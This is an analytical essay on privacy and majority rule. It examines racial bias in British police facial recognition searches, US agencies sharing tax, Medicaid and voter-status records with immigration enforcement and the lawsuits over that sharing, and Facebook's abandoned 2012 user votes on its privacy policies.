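Facial recognition software finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a template, a long list of numbers. Developers train the software to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. In a search, the software compares the template of a new picture with those of stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. The police set a threshold, and the software returns only pairs that score above it. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people the police want, but also returns more strangers who resemble them.

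British police use facial recognition in two main ways. In an after-the-event search, they compare a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million photographs of people whom the police have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator checks the results and passes any likely match to an investigator, who should treat it as a lead and not as evidence. In live scanning, cameras film everyone who walks past, often from a van, and the system compares their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. Officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone the system flags, and the system deletes the faces that match nobody on the list. POST, Parliament's research office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live scanning in March 2026. Officers can also photograph a person they have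 stopped and search for the face by phone, as American immigration officers now do.

The two main police uses of facial recognition put different people at risk. A live scan can misidentify a passer-by. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match, until he proved who he was. When police search a database after the event, they can wrongly match anyone whose photograph is in it, even someone who was nowhere near the camera. The civil-liberties group Liberty (2026) took up the case of Alvi Choudhury, an Asian man whom police wrongly arrested for a burglary 100 miles away.

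### Who supports it

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. Its report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), found that 64 per cent supported police use of the technology and 11 per cent opposed it. After-the-event searches were at least sometimes acceptable to 97 per cent, and live scanning for suspects to 88 per cent. An Ipsos poll, *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, also found support in February 2026. In June 2026 the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* found that most of the 36 Londoners who took part wanted the police to use more technology, but with conditions.

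In the Home Office survey, white people were significantly more likely to support police facial recognition and Black people to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, an area with live scanning. In a separate national survey, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39 per cent of the whole population.

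A person may worry about facial recognition and still want the police to have it. Support also varied with trust in the police, from 81 per cent among people who trusted them completely to 30 per cent among those who did not trust them at all. Black and Asian people therefore do not form a bloc that a white majority outvotes. But they have more reason to worry, and a test that the government had not yet published when it ran its survey confirmed this.

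### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office had asked the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software used for the database searches. The government published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, on 4 December 2025. It describes a test using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. Some of the pictures resembled custody photographs, and others were selfies or snapshots. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

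The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches in which the volunteer was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was a false match. The table below shows how often each kind of search produced a match at five thresholds. The last two columns apply the false-match rates to an imaginary 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database, 10,000 of them for Black people and the rest for white people.

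| Threshold | Right person found, white | Right person found, Black | False match, white | False match, Black | False matches in 90,000 white searches | False matches in 10,000 Black searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 36 | 550 |
| 0.75 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 2,160 | 2,370 |
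| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 10,440 | 5,100 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a tenth of the searches produce 94 per cent of the false matches. The overall error rate is under 0.6 per cent, which would reassure most people who heard only that figure, but the rate for Asian people was 4.0 per cent. The strangers whom the software returns are mostly from the same group as the person in the picture, so the people who come under suspicion in the 550 cases would mostly be Black.

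The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The laboratory reports a white rate of 0.04 per cent with an equally large standard error, which suggests that all the white errors came from one volunteer. One more such volunteer might have doubled the rate. At a threshold of 0.75, where there were enough errors for a more reliable comparison, the Black rate was about ten times the white rate, rather than more than a hundred times.

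The error rate also differed by sex. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. The volunteers included slightly more Black women than Black men, but the police arrest more than eight times as many Black men as Black women. If the mix of men and women searched matched the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, the 10,000 Black searches would give about 140 false matches instead of 550, and the 90,000 white searches about 15 instead of 36. Black people would still account for about nine in ten of the false matches.

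These counts are not estimates of what happens in police stations. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so many more strangers' faces could score above the threshold. The police and the Home Office have also refused to disclose the threshold they use. The Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where false matches were most numerous.

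### Bridges and the duty to check for bias

British police already had a legal duty to look for this problem. Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest the following March. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of five grounds. The judges held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was deficient for that reason.

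The third ground concerned the duty of public bodies, under the Equality Act 2010, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police had never tried to find out whether its software made more mistakes with some races or with one sex. The manufacturer would not reveal what photographs it had used to train the software, and the force argued that an officer checked every match anyway. The judges had no proof that the software was biased, but held that neither point excused the force from having to satisfy itself that the software was not biased.

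Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges thought that scanning a passer-by and immediately deleting the result did him negligible harm, and they refused to add up the negligible harms to everyone else the cameras had scanned.

The ruling requires the police to inquire into bias but not to remove any they find. The Home Office updated the database software in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found that the software returned more false matches for women and that its performance varied by race. According to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the laboratory's first findings date from March 2024. Police chiefs learned of them that September and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey, the chiefs reversed this a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match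 had fallen from 56 per cent to 14.

We cannot tell from the size of that fall how many correct matches the police lost. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut the rate of correct matches only from 99.0 to 97.4 per cent, while the rate of false matches fell from 2.7 to 0.2 per cent. Pictures from real crime scenes are often blurred and give lower scores, so the higher threshold probably removed some correct matches as well as many wrong ones. The police have not published a count of how many of the extra leads at the lower threshold identified the right person. They still chose the lower threshold, which produced more leads, although they knew that some groups were more likely than others to appear in them.

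Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, three months before the Home Office asked the public about the technology. The government did not tell respondents that it had evidence of bias, and only 20 per cent of them chose possible bias as a concern. The data protection regulator did not know either. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had heard about the problem only the week before.

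### What changed afterwards

When it published the test, the Home Office said the police had reissued their guidance and training and updated their equality assessments. It had also bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was available, and Cognitec says the later versions greatly reduced the bias.

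The replacement software did much better on the same volunteers' photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that it made no mistakes for any group across a wide band of thresholds. Below that band, at a setting that gave false matches in 5 per cent of searches, the only significant difference was between age groups. So the large racial gap in false matches came from a particular product and was not inevitable in face searches. But above the band, the software missed more Black people than white people.

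In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asked the Home Secretary whether the police had to keep to the fair settings, whether forces were still using the old software, and how many people they had arrested after a wrong identification. In November the Home Office said that forces could begin to roll out the new software in 2027, almost three years after the first findings.

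Officials have relied on human checks in the meantime. The inspectorate reported on these checks that month, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises its findings. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without making enough further inquiries. Some forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed people who should not have been in the database to false matches.

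### Arrests, thresholds and victims

The police have two replies to the charge of unfairness. First, they say the right threshold makes errors equal across groups. This is largely true of live scanning. ID Tech reports that when the laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2023, it found no significant difference between groups at 0.6, the threshold the force used, and no false matches at 0.64. At 0.58 and below, the system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

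Results on the street are less even. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police said it had scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. It recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Even if a third of passers-by had been Black, chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 300 times. The software may not be the only cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more faces to resemble. But ten false alerts in three million scans is a very low rate, so the case against live scanning has to rest mostly on other grounds, such as its effect on people going to a protest.

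For the database searches, the police had a fair threshold available but abandoned it within weeks. A threshold can also shift the unfairness from false matches to missed ones. At 0.9 the old software returned no false matches, but it found the right person in 87 per cent of searches for Black people and 91 per cent of searches for white people.

The second reply, a serious one, is that minorities are also victims of crime. Black people in England and Wales are about four times as likely as white people to die by homicide. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the year before. That fall may have had other causes, but the arrests are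 a benefit, and some of the people they protect are Black.

This is a good argument for having facial recognition, but it does little to justify tolerating the software's bias. If a Black woman's attacker is also Black, software that confuses Black faces is more likely to send detectives after the wrong person. More accurate software would serve both her and the innocent people in the database.

### Ninety votes to ten

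An election measures how many people prefer something, but not how much it matters to them. Suppose 100 people vote on a policy under which 90 of them gain 1 unit each and the other 10 lose 15 units each. It passes by 90 votes to 10. The gains add up to 90 and the losses to 150, so the group is 60 units worse off. The result would be the same whether each loser lost 1 unit or 1,000, although the policy does more harm than good if each loses more than 9.

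Political scientists call this the problem of intensity. Robert Dahl discussed it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) and doubted that any constitutional rule could solve it. Nobody can measure how strongly people feel, and people who knew that strong feelings earned extra weight would exaggerate theirs. Strong feeling is also a poor guide to justice, since the slaveholders Calhoun defended cared intensely about keeping slaves. It is better to ask what each person stands to lose and whether others have any right to take it.

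Even if the total were positive, the ten might still have a fair complaint, especially if the same people lost every time. If they lost 5 units each, the group would gain 40 overall, and the winners could pay them 50 units in compensation and still be better off. When a policy produces a net gain, the winners can usually compensate the losers in some such way. A majority that refuses is asking the minority to bear losses for the majority's benefit.

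Facial recognition fits the example only roughly. Most Black people will never suffer a false match, and they share in the benefits. The losses fall on a few people, such as a man arrested for somebody else's burglary. The gains are concentrated too, because a victim whose attacker goes to prison gains far more than the average resident. Only 23 per cent of respondents to the Home Office survey said the technology made them feel personally safer. No one has measured the gains and losses well enough to say which are larger.

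The judges in Bridges refused to add up many tiny harms into a large one. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should also be somewhat cautious about adding up many tiny gains in safety to outweigh one person's wrongful arrest. But the objection to the old database software holds however the harms and gains are added up, because the police could have had most of the benefit without the extra false matches by using a higher threshold or a newer product.

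### The promised law

The police have so far used facial recognition under general laws on policing, data protection, equality and human rights. The government consulted on a specific law from December 2025 to February 2026. On 4 November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised a statutory framework and a new independent oversight body. The police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and independent testers would have to check it for bias by age, sex and race. In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court to stop a force from using it.

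None of this is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but noted that the Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards the Act itself would contain, and whether the new body would have enough money. The human rights committee had asked in March whether wider use of live scanning should wait for the law, but the government has instead paid to triple the number of vans. In Scotland, ministers intend to make sure the technology is lawful before the police begin to use it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

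### Whose surveillance gets attention

The American legal scholar Mary Anne Franks offers one explanation for why the unequal errors took so long to become a public issue. In *Democratic Surveillance* (2017), she argues that privacy campaigns notice surveillance when it reaches the mainstream. Americans were alarmed in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed that their government was collecting everyone's phone records, but the authorities had watched Black people, poor people and women for generations without a comparable outcry. She thinks reform should start with the people the authorities watch most.

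British opinion partly fits her argument. The most common worry in the Home Office survey, chosen by 68 per cent of people, was that someone might misuse or hack the technology, which could affect anyone. People were also more willing to accept after-the-event searches than live scanning, although the database software had a far worse record of bias. Live cameras film every passer-by, but the database holds only people the police have detained, and most voters do not expect to be among them.

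Her argument is too strong if it means that campaigners ignored everyone else. Bridges was a passer-by whom the cameras had not misidentified, yet his case, which Liberty supported, established the duty to check for bias. Liberty's journalists then helped reveal that the police had lobbied to keep the lower threshold. *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, by StopWatch, which campaigns about unequal policing, gives the false-match rates for each ethnic group.

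Her proposal to start with the people under the heaviest surveillance suggests judging a system by its error rate for the group it serves worst. A 1 per cent limit on the false-match rate for every group would have barred the police from using the old software at a match threshold of 0.8, where the rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent, or even at 0.85, where it was 1.2 per cent.

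## The United States, 2025 and 2026: pooling government records for immigration enforcement

In 2025 American immigration officials began searching records that other agencies had collected to assess tax, pay for medical care and run the pension system. They wanted to find people living in the country unlawfully and to help states check whether registered voters were citizens. British police, by contrast, searched photographs they had taken themselves of people they had detained. Congress had not voted specifically on the American programmes, and the people officials most wanted to find were not eligible to vote.

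### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14243, published by the White House as *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025). Executive orders instruct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. The order's stated purpose is to end duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. It tells agency heads to give federal officials access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and combine them. The law firm Akin Gump notes that agency heads must also obtain "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money. The watchdog group POGO argues, in *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, that the order has little to do with efficiency and helps deportation at the expense of privacy.

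The order told agencies to go only as far as the law allowed, and the law already put barriers between them.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

Some of those barriers were deliberate. In the 1960s advisers proposed a national data centre that would combine agencies' records on each person, probably by Social Security number. After a public outcry, Congress held hearings and, in 1974, passed the Privacy Act. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

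The Act forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without consent, even to another agency, unless an exception applies. Agencies must keep records accurate enough to treat people fairly. Before they put records to a new use, they must publish a notice and give the public thirty days to comment. In 1988 Congress required agencies to have a written agreement before matching records by computer, and specified that nothing in the new rules authorised a national data bank.

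The most important exception here is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Agencies write and publish their own lists of routine uses, so the limits of the exception depend on how strictly courts read "compatible". A second exception lets agencies share particular records in response to a written law enforcement request, which suits the pursuit of one suspect better than a search through millions of people's records. The government also argues that some later statutes override the Act altogether.

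The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so people in the country unlawfully depend on separate rules about tax and health records.

### Tax addresses

People without Social Security numbers, most of them non-citizens, can pay income tax under a number issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For decades the IRS had assured them that it would not let immigration officers use their information. As a result, the IRS had home addresses for many people whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, could not find.

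Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, after Watergate exposed presidential abuse of them (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). One exception lets the IRS disclose some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, this exception is the main point in dispute. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant to a particular criminal investigation. Living in the United States without permission is usually a civil violation, although wilfully ignoring a deportation order is a crime.

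In April 2025 the IRS and ICE signed an agreement to use this exception. ICE asked for the addresses of nearly 1.3 million people, and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches, according to FedScoop. The sharing began on 4 August, according to the groups that sued.

On 24 February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to halt the agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026). But a lower court had already blocked the procedure the IRS used to carry it out. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026) reports that the IRS then admitted it had disclosed addresses without checking that ICE's requests met the legal conditions, even where the address ICE supplied was plainly deficient. On 8 September a different panel of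 the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the block.

Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts had issued a second block in February. She found that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of separating data for criminal investigations from its civil deportation work, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*. The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 October 2026, the appeal judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception would let it obtain almost anybody's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

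### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, has about 79 million enrollees. The states run it but send enrollees' records to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. Most people who are in the country unlawfully cannot get full coverage, but Medicaid pays for their emergency treatment, and some states, including California, have used their own money to cover more.

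The federal health agency had long refused to share patients' data with ICE, and since at least 2013 ICE's own policy had been not to use such data for immigration enforcement. MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026), a reposted news report, says the sharing began in June 2025. A group of states sued on 1 July, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily blocked the sharing.

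In late December Chhabria let ICE receive six facts about people unlawfully present: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. He found that this was "clearly authorized by law", as quoted in The Washington Times (2025), and that the agencies had now explained their change of policy. He continued to block anything more, such as health records, because the agencies had not said what else they wanted or why the six facts would not be enough. According to the legal news site Law&Crime, he also ruled that officials could not share even these facts if they could not separate them from information about citizens or permanent residents. *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that on 3 September 2026 he made clear that people with valid visas were protected too.

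The Medicaid ruling is the government's clearest success on the merits. It also shows that an agency's assurance offers little legal protection, since officials may reverse a policy if they give adequate reasons.

### SAVE

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) programme in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of non-citizens applying for benefits. Officials looked up one person at a time, usually by immigration number, and could learn nothing from the system about most people born in the United States.

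On 25 March 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs SAVE and includes ICE, to help states verify the citizenship of voters. Two months later the department connected SAVE to the main file of the Social Security Administration, which covers nearly everyone with a Social Security number. A search now works as follows:

1. A state official uploads a list of names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
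2. DHS passes the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with its own file.
3. The Social Security Administration returns its record of each person's citizenship, place of birth and whether they have died. If the official gave only the last four digits of a Social Security number, DHS also receives the full number.
4. If the record does not confirm citizenship but includes an immigration number, the system searches sixteen more federal databases, and an analyst may review the case.
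5. The state receives an answer. If it does not confirm citizenship, DHS tells officials to ask the voter for proof.

The government says the system handled more than a million requests a day. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that states had used it to check tens of millions of voters.

The weak point is the citizenship field, because the Social Security Administration records citizenship when someone applies for a card and does not require people who later become citizens to report the change. Its file may therefore still list them as foreigners. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes a Virginia voter who tried and failed to correct the entry before the November 2025 elections. Texas officials required citizens misclassified in the records to prove their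 citizenship and cancelled some of their registrations. The Washington Times reports testimony that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, which includes Austin, had already proved they were citizens.

On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the enlarged system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and set it aside. She cited privacy reviews from July and September 2025 in which DHS had recorded that the system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her ruling. On 25 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections, the Supreme Court let the government use the system while the appeal continues, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump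 administration to use SAVE database*.

### The government's case

The government says it is carrying out laws that Congress passed. The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026) relies on a 1996 statute requiring immigration officials to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status. The statute also bars other laws from restricting the sharing of such information. The department reasons that a duty to answer includes permission to look in the files that contain the answer. It has some evidence that the old system did not meet that duty, because five states had sued over SAVE's inability to answer most of their questions.

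The two lower courts did not accept that the 1996 statute overrides the privacy laws. A duty to answer questions can mean a duty to answer from records the agency already holds, and Congress had shown in 1974 and 1988 that it did not want agencies to link their databases without specific authority. The Supreme Court may still adopt the government's reading. Until it does, the government's claim to be enforcing Congress's will is only partly right, because Congress also passed the laws that protect these records.

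In response to concerns about errors, the government argues that SAVE never classifies anyone as a non-citizen. It says the system only fails to confirm citizenship, and the states decide whom to remove from the voter rolls. The D.C. Circuit answered that the states were reacting predictably to the federal result. Justice Harlan had addressed a similar argument in 1958, when Alabama disclaimed responsibility for what employers would do with the NAACP's membership list.

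The evidence on fraud is mixed, and the best of it comes from a narrower programme. Congress had given the Treasury temporary access to the full federal list of deaths, and in January 2025 the Treasury reported that this had stopped or recovered $31 million of improper payments in five months. That check used only death records and gave nobody's address to the police. The voter checks have found much less. In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 possible non-citizens among more than 18 million registered voters, or about one in 6,600. Some of them were citizens. Election officials have good reason to remove the others, who had no right to be registered, but with so few people flagged, the wrongly flagged citizens are a large part of the total.

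The tax addresses have even less to do with fraud, since the people ICE was looking for were in the file because they had filed their taxes.

### Broken assurances and fear

The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes that officials had explicitly told people joining Medicaid that their information would not be used for immigration enforcement. Patients could have gone without coverage, and workers without Social Security numbers could have stayed off the tax rolls. They gave the government their addresses because it had told them this was safe.

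The government can argue that one administration's officials cannot bind the next, and that nobody gains a right to live in the country unlawfully because he once filled in a form. Both points have some force, and they justify telling future applicants that the policy has changed so that they can decide whether to apply. But they do not make it fair to use addresses that people supplied under the old assurance, just as Congress's wartime change of the law did not make it fair to use answers to the 1940 census.

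Critics also predict that people will avoid doctors and stop filing tax returns. In a brief published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026), members of Congress argue that lawmakers made tax records confidential so that everyone would keep filing. The Budget Lab at Yale University projected in 2025 that the agreement with ICE could cost about $313 billion in lost tax revenue over ten years. The projection depends on how many people stop filing, and ranges from $147 billion to $479 billion.

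There is better evidence on an earlier programme, Secure Communities, which the government extended across the country between 2008 and 2013. It automatically sent immigration officials the fingerprints that local police took from anyone they arrested. The economists Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compared places and periods with more and less enforcement under the programme, and found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food assistance or sign up for subsidised health insurance, especially if they lived with non-citizens. Citizens could not be deported, but the programme still harmed them because an application that lists a household also gives the government the address of everyone in it. The effect of sharing Medicaid data could be larger, since it exposes patients directly, or smaller, if few of them have heard of it.

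### What is left of Tocqueville's safeguard

Tocqueville saw the majority's dependence on local officers as an obstacle to tyranny. Pooled records remove much of that obstacle, because an ICE officer who wants an address no longer needs a town clerk, a county sheriff or a neighbour to supply it.

Automated bulk processing removes the official who used to look at each request. An employee who handles requests one by one can notice that a form is incomplete and send it back. The IRS instead ran ICE's list through an automated process, and the D.C. Circuit objected that the process had no individual review or other means of making sure that the requests were lawful.

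Secure Communities had already used a shared database to get around local resistance. In 2011 the governors of Illinois, New York and Massachusetts tried to withdraw from the program. The federal government told them that it did not need their consent, because the police already sent fingerprints to the FBI for criminal checks and the FBI could pass them on to immigration officials. The states could have prevented this only by giving up the criminal checks too.

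Some of the old limits on the government's capacity remain. The IRS matched fewer than 4 per cent of the people on ICE's list, and an address is of little use until officers go there. But Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025, partly to hire more officers.

States have the most power over information that only they hold. Since *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme. New York's motor vehicle department, for example, issues driving licences without asking for proof of lawful status, and state law forbids it from giving immigration agencies its records without a court order. The Justice Department sued to overturn that law, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2025. When the Department of Agriculture demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people receiving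 food assistance, about twenty states refused and went to court. In October 2025 a judge stopped the department from withholding funds from them as punishment. In January 2026 another judge dismissed a federal suit for California's complete voter list.

But a state can withhold only the records it controls. Tax returns go straight from the taxpayer to the federal government. Medicaid records pass through the states, but the states must report them to receive federal funds, so those that objected had to sue after the data had moved. State limits on sharing government records also don't cover data held by private companies. *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) reports that immigration agents use phone location data and licence-plate readers that companies run, and that the director of the FBI has confirmed buying information on Americans from data brokers.

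Some states have instead used their power to support data pooling. Florida, Iowa, Indiana, Ohio and Texas sued for more citizenship data, and Texas officials cancelled citizens' registrations. After Sooknanan's ruling DHS switched off the new features, but a federal court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for the four states that had settled their case there, so for part of the summer of 2026 the available features varied by state. The limits on Medicaid sharing likewise cover data from the states that sued. Immigrants' protection therefore depends partly on where they live, much as Tocqueville expected, but moving to a friendlier state does not remove their records from a federal database.

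### Was a majority at work?

Tocqueville's idea of majority tyranny fits this case badly. Non-citizens are excluded from the electorate. Naturalised citizens can vote, but an out-of-date entry in a government file can get them removed from the voters' roll.

It is also unclear whether a majority chose this data sharing. Trump won the 2024 election with 49.8 per cent of the popular vote after promising mass deportations. The sharing programmes came from executive orders and agreements between agencies, whereas Congress had passed the laws that restricted such sharing. Congress narrowly voted to fund more immigration officers, but it did not vote to give them access to tax or health records.

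Poll results depend on the question asked. In October 2024 Gallup found that 83 per cent of Americans favoured requiring proof of citizenship from people registering to vote for the first time. In June 2025 it found that 38 per cent wanted to deport everyone living in the country illegally, down from 47 per cent a year earlier, and that 78 per cent favoured giving them a chance to become citizens. A politician could cite the 83 per cent in support of SAVE and an opponent could cite the 78 per cent against the tax agreement, but neither question was about pooling records.

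Tocqueville's distinction between tyranny and arbitrary power is more useful here than his account of majorities. The courts mostly considered whether officials had followed the statutes, which is a test of whether power was used arbitrarily. Where they found that officials had not, Congress could make the same disclosures lawful by changing the law.

### Assuming the worst

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021), the American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson proposes a way of judging police surveillance technology that does not depend on who holds office or how popular that person is. Some people trust the police to use such technology well, some see any new police power as a trap for the less powerful and want to ban it, and others try to manage it with rules and audits. Ferguson would start by assuming that officials will abuse the power, and then work out what constraints would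 be needed to stop them. He takes the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, as his model because its drafters feared a tyrannical central government but did not forbid all searches.

Under the tyrant test, a government could use a surveillance technology only if legislatures, courts and local communities had real authority over it and individuals had rights they could enforce. This would replace Tocqueville's accidental safeguard with a deliberate one.

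The test separates the programmes fairly well. A tyrant would have little use for a list of dead people, but would find it very useful to have home addresses that one agency can obtain from another without telling the people concerned. The places of birth that SAVE sends to DHS would also be very useful, because he could use them to pick out foreign-born voters. The First Circuit's judges reasoned similarly when they asked whose tax returns the government could reach next.

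One objection is that almost any capable government would fail the test, since a tyrant could misuse the tax office or the pension system. Ferguson answers that the test requires checks on a power, not its abolition. A harder problem is that checks can take effect too late. The Privacy Act was a check written by people who feared a national data bank. DHS kept the enlarged SAVE running after it had recorded in its own reviews that the system broke the Act, and the ruling against it came thirteen months after the launch. By then states had searched the records of tens of millions of voters.

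## Facebook and California: majorities that wanted more privacy

In the earlier cases, governments were the main threat to people's privacy. Companies now hold equally detailed records, and when people have been able to vote on what companies may do with them, most of those who voted have wanted more privacy. Facebook's users voted this way in 2012, but the company overruled them. A 2020 vote in California led to a stricter privacy law. Polls suggest that most Americans also want a stricter law, but Congress has never passed a general privacy law.

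### Facebook's vote

Early in 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and many users thought it was claiming permanent rights over everything they had posted. It withdrew the change after about 150,000 people objected, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised users a say in future rules. DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012) describes the system that followed. A proposal that drew more than 7,000 substantive comments went to a vote of all users, and the result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part and advisory otherwise.

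Facebook held three votes under this rule, and none came close to the threshold.

| Vote | Users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million |

In 2009 Facebook's users voted on new governing documents that the company favoured, and it adopted them despite low turnout. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook would consider lowering the turnout threshold, but it was still 30 per cent in 2012. In June of that year, 87 per cent of voters wanted to keep the existing policies, and Facebook changed them anyway.

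In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end user voting and to share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. It complained that the voting system rewarded the number of comments over their quality. It had a point, because a fixed number of comments triggered a vote, while the threshold for winning was a percentage of users. As eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* noted, votes therefore became easier to trigger and harder to win as Facebook grew.

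Users had seven days to vote. Schrage (2012) announced for Facebook in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88 per cent, wanted to keep the old policies. About one user in 1,500 had voted. The rule required nearly 450 times as many voters, more than twice the number of people who voted in that year's American presidential election. Facebook adopted the changes the next day, and its users have not had a vote since.

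We cannot infer what a billion people thought from the 88 per cent, because people who are angry about a change are more likely to vote on it. But the low turnout is not evidence that the rest agreed, since anyone who knew the rule knew that the result would not be binding unless 300 million other people voted in the same week. Everyone who stayed away, for whatever reason, helped the company. Facebook could reasonably object to letting 0.07 per cent of its users make rules for everyone, but a poll of a few thousand randomly chosen users would have given it a far better idea of what the rest wanted.

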